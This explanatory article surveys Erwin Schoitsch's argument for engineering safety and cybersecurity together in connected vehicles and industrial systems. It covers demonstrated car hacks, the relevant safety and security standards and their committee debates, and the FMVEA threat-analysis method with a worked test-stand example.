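# Erwin Schoitsch on engineering safety and security together in cyber-physical systems

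## Why connected machines must be secure to be safe

Erwin Schoitsch is an engineer at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Vienna. He works on computer systems whose failure can injure people. His main argument, much of it developed with colleagues, is that protecting against accidents and protecting against attackers have become one engineering problem. The argument concerns cyber-physical systems, such as cars and production lines, in which computers sense and control physical processes. If such a machine accepts messages from outside, a false command can cause the same injury as a broken part.

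Schoitsch has worked for AIT and its predecessors for more than fifty years. He retired in 2010 and has since worked as a freelancer, mainly in large European research projects, where he usually carries results into technical standards and brings the standards back to the project. He did this for a project on artificial intelligence in manufacturing (Schoitsch, 2025, *AIMS5.0 Standardization Impact*). He has helped to write IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional safety, since work on it began in the 1980s, and he also sits on committees for industrial cybersecurity, road vehicles and AI. *Hochzuverlässige eingebettete Systeme für kritische Echtzeit-Anwendungen* (Schoitsch, 2006), a talk on highly dependable embedded systems, already presented "holistic" safety and security design as a challenge.

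He also chairs DECSoS with Amund Skavhaug of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The workshop has met alongside the computer safety conference SAFECOMP since 2006. The call for SAFECOMP's *21st International Workshop on Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems and Systems-of-Systems* (2026) still lists safety and security co-engineering among its topics. Co-engineering means developing the two in coordinated or shared steps throughout a system's life.

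Safety and security engineers use different terms. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, so that malfunctions do not cause unacceptable risk. It covers an airbag controller that fires for no reason on a motorway, but not a sharp edge on the bonnet, which is another kind of safety problem. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are potential sources of physical harm. Cybersecurity, or security for short, is the protection of a system against deliberate attack or unauthorised action. Security engineers look for threats, which are possible attacks that could cause damage, and vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit.

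Four standards recur below. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. IEC 62443 covers the cybersecurity of industrial automation and control systems. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. Each industry has one standard for accidents and another for attacks, and Schoitsch has spent a good part of his committee work on the gap between them.

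### From an open car to a hazard for many

Schoitsch, Schmittner, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *The Need for Safety and Cyber-Security Co-engineering and Standardization*, begin with the time when a car was a separate unit that interacted with other road users only physically. Its driver was fully responsible for it, as the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic assumes. To find out what could go wrong, an engineer could look at the car and its driver.

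A connected car is an open system that outsiders can reach through Bluetooth, its cellular telematics link, the in-car Wi-Fi and the maintenance port. Schoitsch (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Automated Driving*, adds tyre-pressure sensors, keyless entry and the automatic emergency call, and points out that even a car without the newer networking has several of these entry points.

The argument depends on the claim that manufacturers had not fully separated the systems for entertainment, communication and maintenance from the systems that drive the car. An attacker who got into the first group could therefore influence the second. Experiments had shown that such an attacker could stop the engine of a running car or jam the brakes.

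In the best-known demonstration, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired* who had agreed to the test, was driving it. They got in through the entertainment system's cellular connection and worked through to the controls, starting with the fans, radio and wipers. In Schoitsch's loose account, speed control and braking then failed at a motorway ramp and the attackers took over the steering wheel. Greenberg's own report says that he lost acceleration on the motorway, but that the brakes failed only later, in an empty lot, where the researchers could turn the wheel only in reverse gear. They therefore had less control at speed than Schoitsch's summary suggests, although losing acceleration among lorries is still dangerous. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles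 in the United States to fix the vulnerability.

Other cases on his list show how varied the routes are. Researchers reached the brakes of a Corvette through a dongle that insurers hand out to record driving, which the carmaker did not build and could not have examined when it designed the car. Others switched off Volkswagen airbags with a manipulated USB stick. A flaw in the Nissan Leaf exposed the charging, the climate control and the record of past journeys. The security researcher Troy Hunt reported it to Nissan on 23 January 2016, and the company shut the service down on 25 February. This flaw threatened the owner's privacy and battery far more than anyone's life, so not every "car hack" on such a list is strong evidence about safety.

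So far the harm is limited to one car, but the last step concerns a system of systems, meaning independently built systems that are connected and depend on one another, such as vehicles and traffic control. A fault or false message in one vehicle can spread to others and endanger them all at once. Schoitsch and colleagues compare the possible result to the mass collisions that bad weather causes, and note that an attack on a traffic control system might also make vehicles crash. Roadside equipment that used to be passive now sends data that cars act on.

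Heegaard and Schoitsch, in *Safety & Security Co-engineering*, an introduction to a special issue of the magazine *ERCIM News*, make the same point about power grids, factories and hospitals. Many of the parts are older systems that nobody designed for integration. Different owners run them, often with only a service contract between them, and no one has a view of the whole. The combined system can behave in ways that none of the builders foresaw. Heegaard and Schoitsch conclude that safety certification can no longer assume that a system's behaviour is predictable enough to approve in advance.

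### How far the conclusion holds

From this chain, the 2015 paper concludes that nobody can regard an open vehicle system as safe until its security has been assessed and assured. This is better read as a claim about what an engineer is entitled to assert. It would be false as a statement of fact, because a connected car that no one has examined may run for fifteen years and hurt nobody. An engineer who calls a car safe is claiming to have considered the foreseeable ways it could injure people and to have a good answer to each. Remote attacks have been foreseeable by any ordinary standard since 2015, so an analysis that omits them is incomplete.

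A car needs a security assessment even if its networked radio has no link to its brakes. The separation keeps an attack on the radio from reaching the brakes, but somebody has to check that it is real and that it will still hold after a workshop connects its laptop or the owner plugs something in. The separation does reduce the security work needed to make the car safe, perhaps by a lot.

Two other limits are more serious. First, every case on Schoitsch's list is a demonstration or a disclosure by researchers. Such cases prove that an attack is possible but give little indication of how often criminals will use it to injure people. Second, the conclusion calls for both a safety and a security assessment, but it does not follow that one team must do both, or even that two teams must talk much. Each team could write its own report, and the manufacturer could file them side by side. To show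 that the two must be done together, Schoitsch needs cases in which safety and security requirements conflict, so that neither team can finish its work alone, and he has three good ones.

### Platoons, updates and position data

In a platoon, vehicles on a motorway automatically follow a lead vehicle. The leader transmits what it is doing, and each follower acts on that message, using its own short-range sensors as a second source of information. Platooning is attractive because it lets vehicles drive closer together than human reaction times would allow. At 80 km/h a lorry covers about 22 metres a second, so a ten-metre gap leaves under half a second to react.

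If a following lorry receives a message it cannot authenticate, the natural security response is to discard it. But the stream of messages from the lead lorry makes the short gap tolerable, so a follower that suddenly stops using them has to fall back on its sensors and open the gap, with another lorry close behind. The rule for rejecting messages therefore also affects following distance. Whether the sensors can override a message is a safety decision, and it affects how much damage a forged message can do.

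Schoitsch raises two further difficulties with platoons, liability and the age of the cars. In 2016 it was unclear whether the first driver would be liable for an accident, and how to keep the drivers behind alert. A car may also stay on the road for ten years or longer, and in that time attackers can break its cryptographic keys and its electronics can wear out.

Security weakens as a system ages and has to be repaired, which leads to remote updates. A manufacturer that can send new software over the air avoids an expensive recall and can close a vulnerability within days. In 2015 BMW repaired a flaw in its ConnectedDrive service by sending a patch through the service itself, whereas Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to Jeep owners. But an update channel can also replace the software that controls the brakes, and Schoitsch's example is an upgrade to the anti-lock braking system.

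Schoitsch argues that being stationary is not enough for a car to install such an upgrade safely, because cars often stop in situations where they may have to move again at once. A car might be waiting at a red light, or at the tail of a traffic jam with an ambulance coming up from behind. If its brake controller is halfway through an installation, the car cannot safely drive off, because it cannot be relied on to stop.

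Schoitsch asks for a safe situation, a secure transfer, and an update that the manufacturer has proven for the actual software configuration of the individual car. For a brake controller, this means roughly that the car is parked and will stay parked until the installation ends, the software really comes from the manufacturer, it fits the other versions on board, and the car returns to a working state or refuses to start if the power fails midway. Security engineers know how to check the origin of the software, but they have no particular reason to consider whether a vehicle such as an ambulance might have to drive during the installation.

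Updates also create a conflict between security and safety practice. Security requires regular changes as people discover new weaknesses. The safety engineer's instinct, Schoitsch and colleagues write, is "never touch a certified system", because evidence gathered for the old version may not apply to the new one. A one-off certificate in either field is not enough for a machine that changes every few months. Schoitsch and colleagues mention research on certification at run time, in which a system would keep checking the conditions of its approval while it operates.

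In the third case, privacy conflicts with both safety and security. For safety, a vehicle should broadcast its position and movement to everybody nearby as often as possible. For security, each message should carry some proof of identity, because otherwise anyone could send messages from a car that doesn't exist. For privacy, the vehicle should send as little as possible and send it anonymously, because a series of signed positions records where somebody went. No design can fully meet all three demands. A common compromise is for vehicles to sign messages under temporary pseudonyms and change them often. If a vehicle changes them too rarely, an eavesdropper can follow it across a city. If it changes them at the wrong moment, the cars around it may lose track of which vehicle is which in the middle of a junction. Schoitsch and colleagues want engineers to settle such conflicts together at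 design time, and the case for doing so is strong here because the right interval between changes depends on all three requirements.

### The driver as fallback

All this applies to cars with an attentive driver, who can sometimes recover, as Greenberg did when he rolled his Jeep down an exit ramp and restarted it. Automation gradually removes that driver. SAE International, an engineering society, grades it from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. In 2016 most driver assistance was at level 2, where the human must watch the road the whole time.

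Under ISO 26262, the strictness of the safety requirements for a hazard depends partly on its "controllability", or how likely the driver is to keep control when something fails. Schoitsch argued that engineers could rely on drivers less and less, citing the May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semi-trailer crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. He reasoned that people will stop watching an automated system that works well for months, and that engineers have to allow for this foreseeable misuse. He expected the most dangerous phase to be the long transition, when cars are highly but not fully automated.

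Schoitsch wrote while the investigation was still open. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, in September 2017, supports what he wrote about the driver. The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It added that Tesla's design had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

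Schoitsch suspected that the vision system had failed to identify a crossing vehicle under certain conditions, but according to the board, Tesla had never designed the automation to recognise crossing traffic. Because nothing had malfunctioned, the crash did not quite test a rating of how drivers cope with malfunctions. No one had attacked the car either. The crash supports one step in Schoitsch's argument, that a driver who supervises automation is a poor safety device. A reasonable inference for security is that if the driver is no longer watching, the car will carry out a false command without anyone intervening.

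Schoitsch reports calculations that about 100 million km of driving would be needed for statistically relevant trust that a fully automated vehicle is no less safe than a human driver. This figure is easy to check. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5% gives *rn* ≈ 3, so after *n* kilometres with no deaths, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

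For 100 million km, the bound is 3 deaths per 100 million km. By the government's count, US roads in 2016 saw about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or roughly 0.7 per 100 million km. A perfect record over Schoitsch's distance would still be consistent with a death rate four times the human one. Lowering the bound to the human average would take about 400 million km without a death, and a system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a one in twenty chance of achieving that. If deaths are the measure, his figure is too low by at least a factor of four. Injuries and minor collisions are far more frequent, so testing against those rates takes much less driving. The error strengthens his practical conclusion that road tests alone are not enough and developers also need simulation.

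The same arithmetic weakens his remark that one death in about 100 million km of Autopilot use was no worse than the statistical average. Tesla's own figure was over 130 million miles, or about 210 million km. A single death over that distance fits any true rate between about 0.01 and 2.7 per 100 million km, so it can hardly show whether Autopilot was worse than average. Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on large roads in good conditions, while the national average includes motorcycles, old cars and country lanes at night.

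Mileage of this kind cannot show that cars are safe from attack, because the calculation treats deaths as random events that will continue at the rate seen so far. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular model can wait and then exploit it in every car of that model on the same afternoon, even if the fleet drove 400 million kilometres without incident the year before.

Others have since reached similar views about autonomy. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes cybersecurity risks that rise with autonomy at every level, from physical hardware to systems of systems. Machine learning adds an attack route that was not in the 2015 chain. An attacker can tamper with the data used to train a car's software, or with what its cameras capture, without attacking the car's network.

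Schoitsch's recent activity has moved in this direction. In their 2026 call, he and Skavhaug ask about functional safety in systems with AI-based elements and about human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task. The workshop met in Valencia on 22 September, and SAFECOMP's final programme included a half-hour plenary discussion on functional safety and AI. Work by Abdelkader Shaaban, Sebastian Chlup and Christoph Schmittner, who co-authored the 2015 paper, was scheduled for the cybersecurity session. It turns the cybersecurity article of the EU's AI Act into rules for automated threat detection. Papers on the safety of autonomous systems were in a separate session, and no title on the day's programme named both subjects.

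## Industrial standards for safety and security

For a long time, engineers had no standard for weighing a short following distance against a strict rule for rejecting messages, because safety and security specialists wrote their standards separately. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues, a group from AIT and the German institute Fraunhofer IESE that includes Schoitsch, trace this split to the origins of the two fields, with safety research having developed around embedded systems and security research around information systems.

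The *ERCIM News* article lists five differences between safety and security: what each discipline assumes about the user's intentions, whether it can quantify risk, how much effort it puts into protection, how it deals with change over time, and how it views off-the-shelf components. The article presents all five as intrinsic conflicts, but some look more like habits of the two disciplines.

Safety and security engineers make fundamentally different assumptions about users. A safety engineer expects operators to make mistakes but not to want an accident, so the protection can include giving them an alarm and a stop button. But a security engineer has to consider that the person using the stop button may be an attacker.

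Safety and security also differ in principle in how far risk can be quantified. Safety engineers use the probability of a hazard to decide how reliable a protective function must be. Nobody can estimate the probability of an attack in the same way, because attackers choose their moment and their motives change. Jens Braband of Siemens adds that a newly discovered vulnerability can change the risk at once (Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*). Engineers can still rate how easy an attack would be, as Schoitsch's colleagues do in their analysis method. The difference is also smaller for software than for hardware, because programming errors do not occur at random either, and safety engineers guard against them mainly through disciplined development.

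Safety and security engineers judge off-the-shelf components differently. Safety engineers find a widely used component reassuring because its failure record is known. Security engineers are concerned that its design is publicly available and that an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. Both are right, because a record of accidental failures does not show whether a component can withstand an attack, just as accident-free mileage does not show that a car is safe from one.

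The difference in how much effort goes into safety and security is mostly habit. Amorim and colleagues call safety non-negotiable and security a business trade-off, but security became a trade-off in office computing, where a breach cost money. That reason does not apply when a breach can injure someone. The difference in how the two fields handle change over time is partly habit and partly real. Security decays, and a system may need an update the day after it goes into production. Engineers are reluctant to change an approved safety system by custom, though the cost of renewing the approval is also a good reason to leave it alone.

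### What IEC 61508 requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published Edition 2 of IEC 61508 in 2010. According to Schoitsch, it was the first functional safety standard to consider that security may affect safety. How far it does so depends on whether its clauses use "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks only a recommendation. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes the clauses.

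Engineers begin with the hazard analysis, in which they *shall* determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that such action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, they *should* carry out a threat analysis. If they have identified threats, they *should* then analyse vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. The safety manual for software *shall* contain details of any security measures "that may have been implemented".

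A manufacturer therefore has to consider attackers and document what it did about them, but the steps in between are recommendations. Schoitsch summarizes the standard as requiring accompanying measures throughout the life cycle, which is more than these clauses require.

IEC 61508 leaves the security work to other standards. Its scope excludes requirements for security policies and services, and notes to both "should" clauses refer the reader to IEC 62443. This division is reasonable, but the notes do not oblige anyone to follow IEC 62443.

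IEC 61511:2016, the process industry's standard derived from IEC 61508, goes further. It requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that provides the necessary resilience against the risks found. The chapter that quotes these clauses still judges both standards insufficient. It tests them against weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House recorded at nuclear plants, where staff charged phones from USB ports in the control room and left factory passwords unchanged. This is a hard test for a general safety standard, and IEC 61508 leaves matters such as phone charging to security standards.

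### Why SL 3 is not SIL 3

Under IEC 62443, engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and conduits through which the zones communicate. As *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains, the strongest controls belong at the boundaries, where they can stop an attack from spreading. Each zone and conduit receives a security level (SL) from 1 to 4. The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508 also run from 1 to 4, so the two scales are easy to confuse. The SIL figures below apply to a protective function that the plant needs no more than once a year.

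| Level | SIL: chance that the function fails when needed | SL: what the system must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Casual or accidental violation |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Simple means, few resources, general skills, low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The same skills with extended resources and high motivation |

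A chemical reactor whose contents give off heat may have a shutdown controller that closes the inlet and opens a vent if the temperature rises too far. If the reactor overheats once a year and the operator will accept an accident at most once in a thousand years, the controller may fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, which requires SIL 3. Engineers can support that figure with failure data, duplicate sensors and regular tests.

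An intruder could make the reactor overheat every day, which would invalidate the assumption of one demand a year. The intruder could also freeze the temperature readings, so that the controller fails to react every time it is needed, regardless of its certified SIL. A controller that can keep out an SL 3 attacker may still operate a valve that sticks. Two controllers with the same SIL can also need very different security if one sits in a locked room without a network and the other accepts remote maintenance.

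Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld who follows these standards closely, defines a SIL as a reliability requirement on a safety function. He says that equating one scale of levels with another is a common mistake (Ladkin 2016, in *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*).

The industrial evidence includes real attacks as well as researchers' demonstrations. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) discusses the first reported cyber-attack on a safety instrumented system, the class of equipment to which the shutdown controller belongs. *Ongoing Standardization Work* (Schoitsch and Schmittner, 2016) also lists a German steel mill that suffered "massive damage" after an attack on its network.

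IEC 62443 has seven groups of requirements, including system integrity, data confidentiality and resource availability, and engineers may set a different SL for each. With five possible levels, including zero for no requirement, that allows 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) also distinguishes between the target level set in the risk analysis, the highest level the components can support, and the level the finished installation achieves.

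The safety and security scales do overlap at the lowest security level, SL 1, which concerns accidents and carelessness that safety engineers have to deal with anyway. Braband compared the 41 SL 1 requirements with railway safety practice and found that safety standards directly cover more than half, and good practice usually meets about another quarter. The rest mostly concern denial of service and traceability.

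Higher up, an attempt to calculate security levels from risk failed. In a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, engineers would rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them to get a risk *R*. The draft took 4 as the tolerable risk and set the target level at

SL = min(4, ⌊*R*/4 − 1/4⌋),

where the brackets mean rounding down. A "major" impact (4) that is "unlikely" (2) gives *R* = 8 and SL 1. A "moderate" impact (3) that is "possible" (3) gives *R* = 9 and SL 2.

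Braband objects that the ratings only put the categories in order, so multiplying them has no meaning. Renumbering "major" as 5 and "critical" as 6 keeps the same order but raises the first case to *R* = 10 and SL 2, although nothing in the plant has changed. The formula also gives SL 0 for low risks, which would leave a safety system without protection even against operator error. It also turns the SL into a measure of risk reduction, while the rest of the series defines it by the attacker. The draft did not pass the vote, and the committee had to start again.

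According to *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), a newer draft standard for machinery, prEN 50742, instead uses "safety-related security levels" based on what could happen if someone corrupted a safety function. Level 0 requires no specific security measures, because the function is isolated or has no effect on safety. The strength of protection therefore depends on the possible harm, not on the probability of an attack, which is unknown.

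Another early idea was to tie SILs to the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its seven evaluation assurance levels run from EAL 1, "functionally tested", to EAL 7, where the developer has formally verified the design. A function with a higher SIL would have needed a higher EAL. The idea made some sense, since IEC 61508 also demands stricter development methods at higher SILs. But *The Need for Safety and Cyber-Security Co-engineering and Standardization* records that it did not find consensus, and industry seemed readier to accept the SLs of IEC 62443.

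Much of the resistance arises because the scales measure different things. An EAL reflects how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, and a SIL reflects how reliably a function must work. The Common Criteria also apply to individual products, while IEC 62443 covers the whole installation, including whether a well-evaluated firewall is in the right place to be useful.

### Three industries, three answers

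TC 65, the IEC committee for industrial measurement, control and automation, set up an ad hoc group on the problem. The group first met in Frankfurt on 28 and 29 October 2014. Its members had to recommend whether to manage safety and security together, in cooperation or separately. Schoitsch, one of several participants who gave overviews, described practice in a range of industries and the results of European research projects.

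The German railway proposal was an example of integrating safety and security. It adds the missing SL 1 requirements to the ordinary safety requirements, so a signalling system needs no extra security certificate at that level. Yet Braband says his railway framework aims to separate safety and security "as far as possible". The two descriptions are compatible because the integration applies only to SL 1, where there is no deliberate attacker. In 2016, Schoitsch and Schmittner still called the treatment of SL 2 to SL 4 an open question.

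Aviation chose to keep safety and security largely separate. Authorities first attached special security conditions to the approval of particular aircraft, and the industry then wrote separate documents on airworthiness security. Machinery experts proposed going further by splitting the requirements from the start and making the company that integrates the machines solely responsible, but most experts disliked the idea.

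IEC 62859 gives safety priority over security in nuclear plants. Security measures must not interfere with the plant's safety objectives or slow down functions important to safety, and engineers have to analyse what happens when a security feature fails. This priority gives engineers a rule for many disputes, but it doesn't help when both options put safety at risk. For example, encryption might slightly delay a shutdown command, while leaving it out might let an intruder block the command altogether.

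Schoitsch favoured integration, and in January 2015 he and his colleagues included this approach in an Austrian proposal for ISO 26262. In TC 65, the ad hoc group reported in 2015 and became Working Group 20, which began work on technical specification 63069. Schoitsch and Schmittner wanted a general template from which each industry could derive its own version. In October 2016 they complained that members were still arguing about the scope, including whether to cover IEC 61508 or only the process-industry standard.

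### IEC TR 63069 and its critics

IEC (2019) published the result, IEC TR 63069, on 20 May 2019. It covers the joint use of all parts of IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, and other industries that use both series may apply it. Schoitsch and Schmittner thus got something close to the scope they wanted, but in a weaker form, because the document is a technical report, which contains guidance and no requirements.

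Its central idea is the "security environment", which it defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". One of its three guiding principles is that security measures should protect safety functions, and that engineers should evaluate those functions on the assumption that the measures work. The other two concern protecting security measures and keeping them compatible with safety measures. In *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (2019), Bruce Hunter, a member of the working group who gave only a personal view, explained them with examples. An emergency password that exists for safety reasons could give an attacker a way in, and a faulty security patch could block a railway interlocking.

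Before publication, Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reduced the procedure to four steps:

1. Assess the security risks and choose countermeasures.
2. Call the collection of countermeasures the security environment.
3. Analyse the safety risks on the assumption that security is assured.
4. Continue the development as usual.

Ladkin's main objection is that nobody has to check whether the security assessment was complete before the safety engineers rely on it. He prefers the approach of ETSI, a European standards body, which defines a security environment relative to an explicit list of threats, so everyone can see that a threat missing from the list may get through. On the same mailing list, in a post titled *IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2019) compared the concept of a security environment to defining a "magic money tree", because everyone would like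 one but the definition helps nobody to build it or to prove that they have it. In *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2020) called the document a "misleading guide".

Hunter conceded that the assumption could have been worded better. As he understood it, the working group wanted to reinforce the rule that a system is not safe unless it is secure. He argued that nobody can assure countermeasures with the certainty a SIL demands, because unknown vulnerabilities and new kinds of attack keep appearing. If a probability in a fault tree is unknown, engineers should by rights enter 1, meaning certain failure. Security experts therefore have to do their part and maintain it, so that safety engineers have a basis for their work.

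In *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, Ladkin (2019) replied that some of Hunter's colleagues meant the sentence literally and wanted the two kinds of evaluation to be completely separate. He also thought joint analysis was more practical than Hunter did, because engineers can trace deliberate and accidental malfunctions with much the same techniques. He thought the real conflict was between the two fields' notions of risk.

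Hunter is right that a safety analysis needs some assumption about attacks, because nobody can supply a probability for them. But this is a reason to write down the assumption and the threats it covers, and to reopen the safety analysis when the list of threats changes, which is closer to Ladkin's position. Ladkin also complains that the harm security measures can do to safety functions was ignored. This complaint is weaker, because on Hunter's account the compatibility principle exists to deal with that harm.

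The OPC Foundation, which maintains a protocol for exchanging data between machines, assumes a suitable security environment in its safety specification and leaves security out of the compliance tests. The company that assembles the final installation has to carry out the threat analysis under IEC 62443. If it does not, the plant can be open to attack even if every component passes its own test. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body, examines the related assumption that defending the network alone will make safety-critical functions resilient.

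### Certificates with conditions

Even a sound security environment weakens over time, so operators again face the conflict between patching a system and leaving it alone. An operator can delay a patch to keep an interlocking stable, but this leaves a published vulnerability open, and installing the patch at once may disturb a carefully approved function. Remote updates speed up installation, but they have their own hazards and do not renew the approval.

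The European project EMC², in which Schoitsch and Schmittner worked, proposed doing part of the certification while systems are in operation. During development, engineers would issue each system a conditional certificate, or ConSert, listing its guarantees and the conditions under which they hold. When systems connect, software would compare each system's conditions with the others' guarantees and work out what the combination can safely do.

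The project's example was a tractor coupled to a round baler. Unwanted hydraulic flow, which could result from a failed sensor or a request from a third-party device, may open the baler's rear gate. The baler's certificate might therefore guarantee that the gate stays shut, provided that the tractor reliably prevents unwanted flow. If the tractor offers only a weaker guarantee, the baler can disable automatic operation of the gate. After a security update to the tractor, its manufacturer would issue a new certificate and the machines would compare certificates again, but the baler would not need to be recertified.

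This would make updates cheaper, but the tractor's manufacturer still has to produce the evidence behind the new certificate. The comparison also covers only conditions that engineers thought to write down. An unknown vulnerability leaves every certificate formally valid, and an attacker who can forge a certificate can make the machines trust each other. In 2016 the project was still investigating how to extend ConSerts to security. Schoitsch and Schmittner also mentioned an alternative in which several virtual machines rotate between being active, being on standby and being cleaned.

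### Edition 3 of IEC 61508

Schoitsch had hoped that the next edition of IEC 61508 would contain more guidance on coordinating safety and security, some of it mandatory. In December 2022 he reported that Edition 3 was at the committee-draft stage, after more than ten years of work including the preliminary phase (Schoitsch (2022), in *Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*). The enquiry on the next draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, ended in May 2025. Voting on the final draft of that part closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, so Edition 2 is still current.

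Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, proposed changing the two "should" clauses to "shall" and requiring manufacturers to write and fulfil security requirements that address the vulnerabilities found. The opposing proposal would have excluded cybersecurity analysis from the standard.

The final draft falls between them. It still requires engineers to consider malevolent action in the hazard and risk analysis, but sets no requirements of its own for dealing with it in other phases. It therefore leaves out Ladkin's demand that manufacturers fulfil their security requirements. The 2025 draft was a little firmer. Under its scope, as it appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, it was "essential" to take measures in all relevant phases once an assessment had found a foreseeable cybersecurity risk. IEC's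 summary of the final scope omits that sentence. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for security, and to IEC TR 63069, which Thomas had called misleading, for coordination between safety and security.

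## Analysing failures and attacks together

IEC 61508 recommends a threat analysis if engineers find that an attack is reasonably foreseeable, but it does not prescribe a method. Schoitsch and his colleagues based theirs on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which safety engineers already used. The US Department of Defense developed FMEA in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable.

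In an FMEA, engineers divide a system into components and work out how each component can fail. For each of these failure modes, they record the possible causes, the effect on the whole system and its severity. If they have the data, they also estimate how often the failure will happen. For example, in a reactor with an automatic shutdown, the temperature sensor may read too low because of a corroded contact. The controller would then leave the inlet open while the reactor overheats.

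An intruder who forges a low reading produces the same effect, but an ordinary FMEA leaves intruders out. In 2014, *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* extended the technique to include them, under the name failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). Christoph Schmittner, Thomas Gruber and Schoitsch of AIT wrote the paper with Peter Puschner of the Vienna University of Technology.

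### From failure modes to threat modes

FMVEA gives each element of a failure a counterpart in an attack. Here is how the two match in the reactor.

| Failure | Attack |
|---|---|
| Failure cause: a contact can corrode | Vulnerability: the controller does not check who sent a reading |
| Random event: moisture reaches the contact | Threat agent: an intruder decides to exploit the weakness |
| Failure mode: the sensor reads too low | Threat mode: the intruder alters the reading |
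| Failure effect: the inlet stays open | Threat effect: the inlet stays open |

The random event and the threat agent match least closely, because a threat agent has a motive and looks for the weakest point, unlike moisture that damages a contact. The 2014 paper treats a vulnerability that no threat agent would exploit as a negligible risk. That is reasonable on the day of the analysis, but a year later a resentful former employee may want to attack a plant that had interested nobody before.

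To find threat modes, engineers go through STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named after the initials of six kinds of attack:

- **Spoofing:** the attacker poses as another person or device.
- **Tampering:** the attacker changes data without permission.
- **Repudiation:** someone can deny an action because nothing proves who did it.
- **Information disclosure:** the attacker reads restricted data.
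- **Denial of service:** the attacker blocks access to a service or function.
- **Elevation of privilege:** the attacker gains rights that belong to a higher level of authority.

Engineers list the failure modes and threat modes of a component separately, then examine causes and effects from both viewpoints. Because the checklist is generic, they can assume that an attack succeeds and work out its consequences before looking for the vulnerability that would allow it. This saves them the effort of finding ways to carry out harmless attacks.

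### Scoring an attack

The paper estimates what it calls "attack probability" by adding four scores, each from 1 to 3:

attack probability = motivation + capabilities + reachability + unusualness

Motivation runs from 1 for a target of opportunity to 3 for the attacker's main target, and capabilities run from low to high. Reachability is 1 for a system with no network, 2 for a private network and 3 for a public one. Unusualness is 1 for restricted technology, 2 for commercially available products and 3 for standard ones. Despite the name, a higher unusualness score means a more familiar system, which attackers are more likely to know how to break into.

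The total runs from 4 to 12 and is ordinal, so it can only rank attacks. An attack that scores 8 is not twice as likely as one that scores 4. The total also hides differences between attacks, since 19 of the 81 possible combinations of scores add up to 8.

The paper's worked example is an engine test stand in a factory. Measurement devices on the stand send readings to a local operator panel and receive their configuration from it. A remote maintenance system checks the devices' condition over GSM, a mobile phone network. The threat mode is spoofing, in which an attacker poses as a measurement device.

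The paper scores two attackers on motivation and capabilities. An insider gets 3 for motivation and 1 for capabilities, a total of 4, while a hacker gets 1 and 2, a total of 3. Links are scored on reachability and unusualness. The GSM link gets 3 for reachability and 2 for unusualness, a total of 5, and the internal link to the panel gets 2 for each, a total of 4.

| What the attacker does | Link | Severity | Insider | Hacker |
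|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends false measurements | Internal | Critical | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false reports of device condition | GSM | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts login credentials | GSM | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts configuration changes | Internal | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

These rows follow the paper's table. The paper's text assigns the links differently, but the table matches the system's layout, in which only the remote maintenance system uses GSM.

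The outcome in the last row is catastrophic because the stand can tilt a running engine to test its lubrication in curves. An attacker could intercept a new configuration and confirm to the panel that the device had received it. If the device then ran a different measuring cycle while the engine was tilted, both the engine and the stand could be destroyed.

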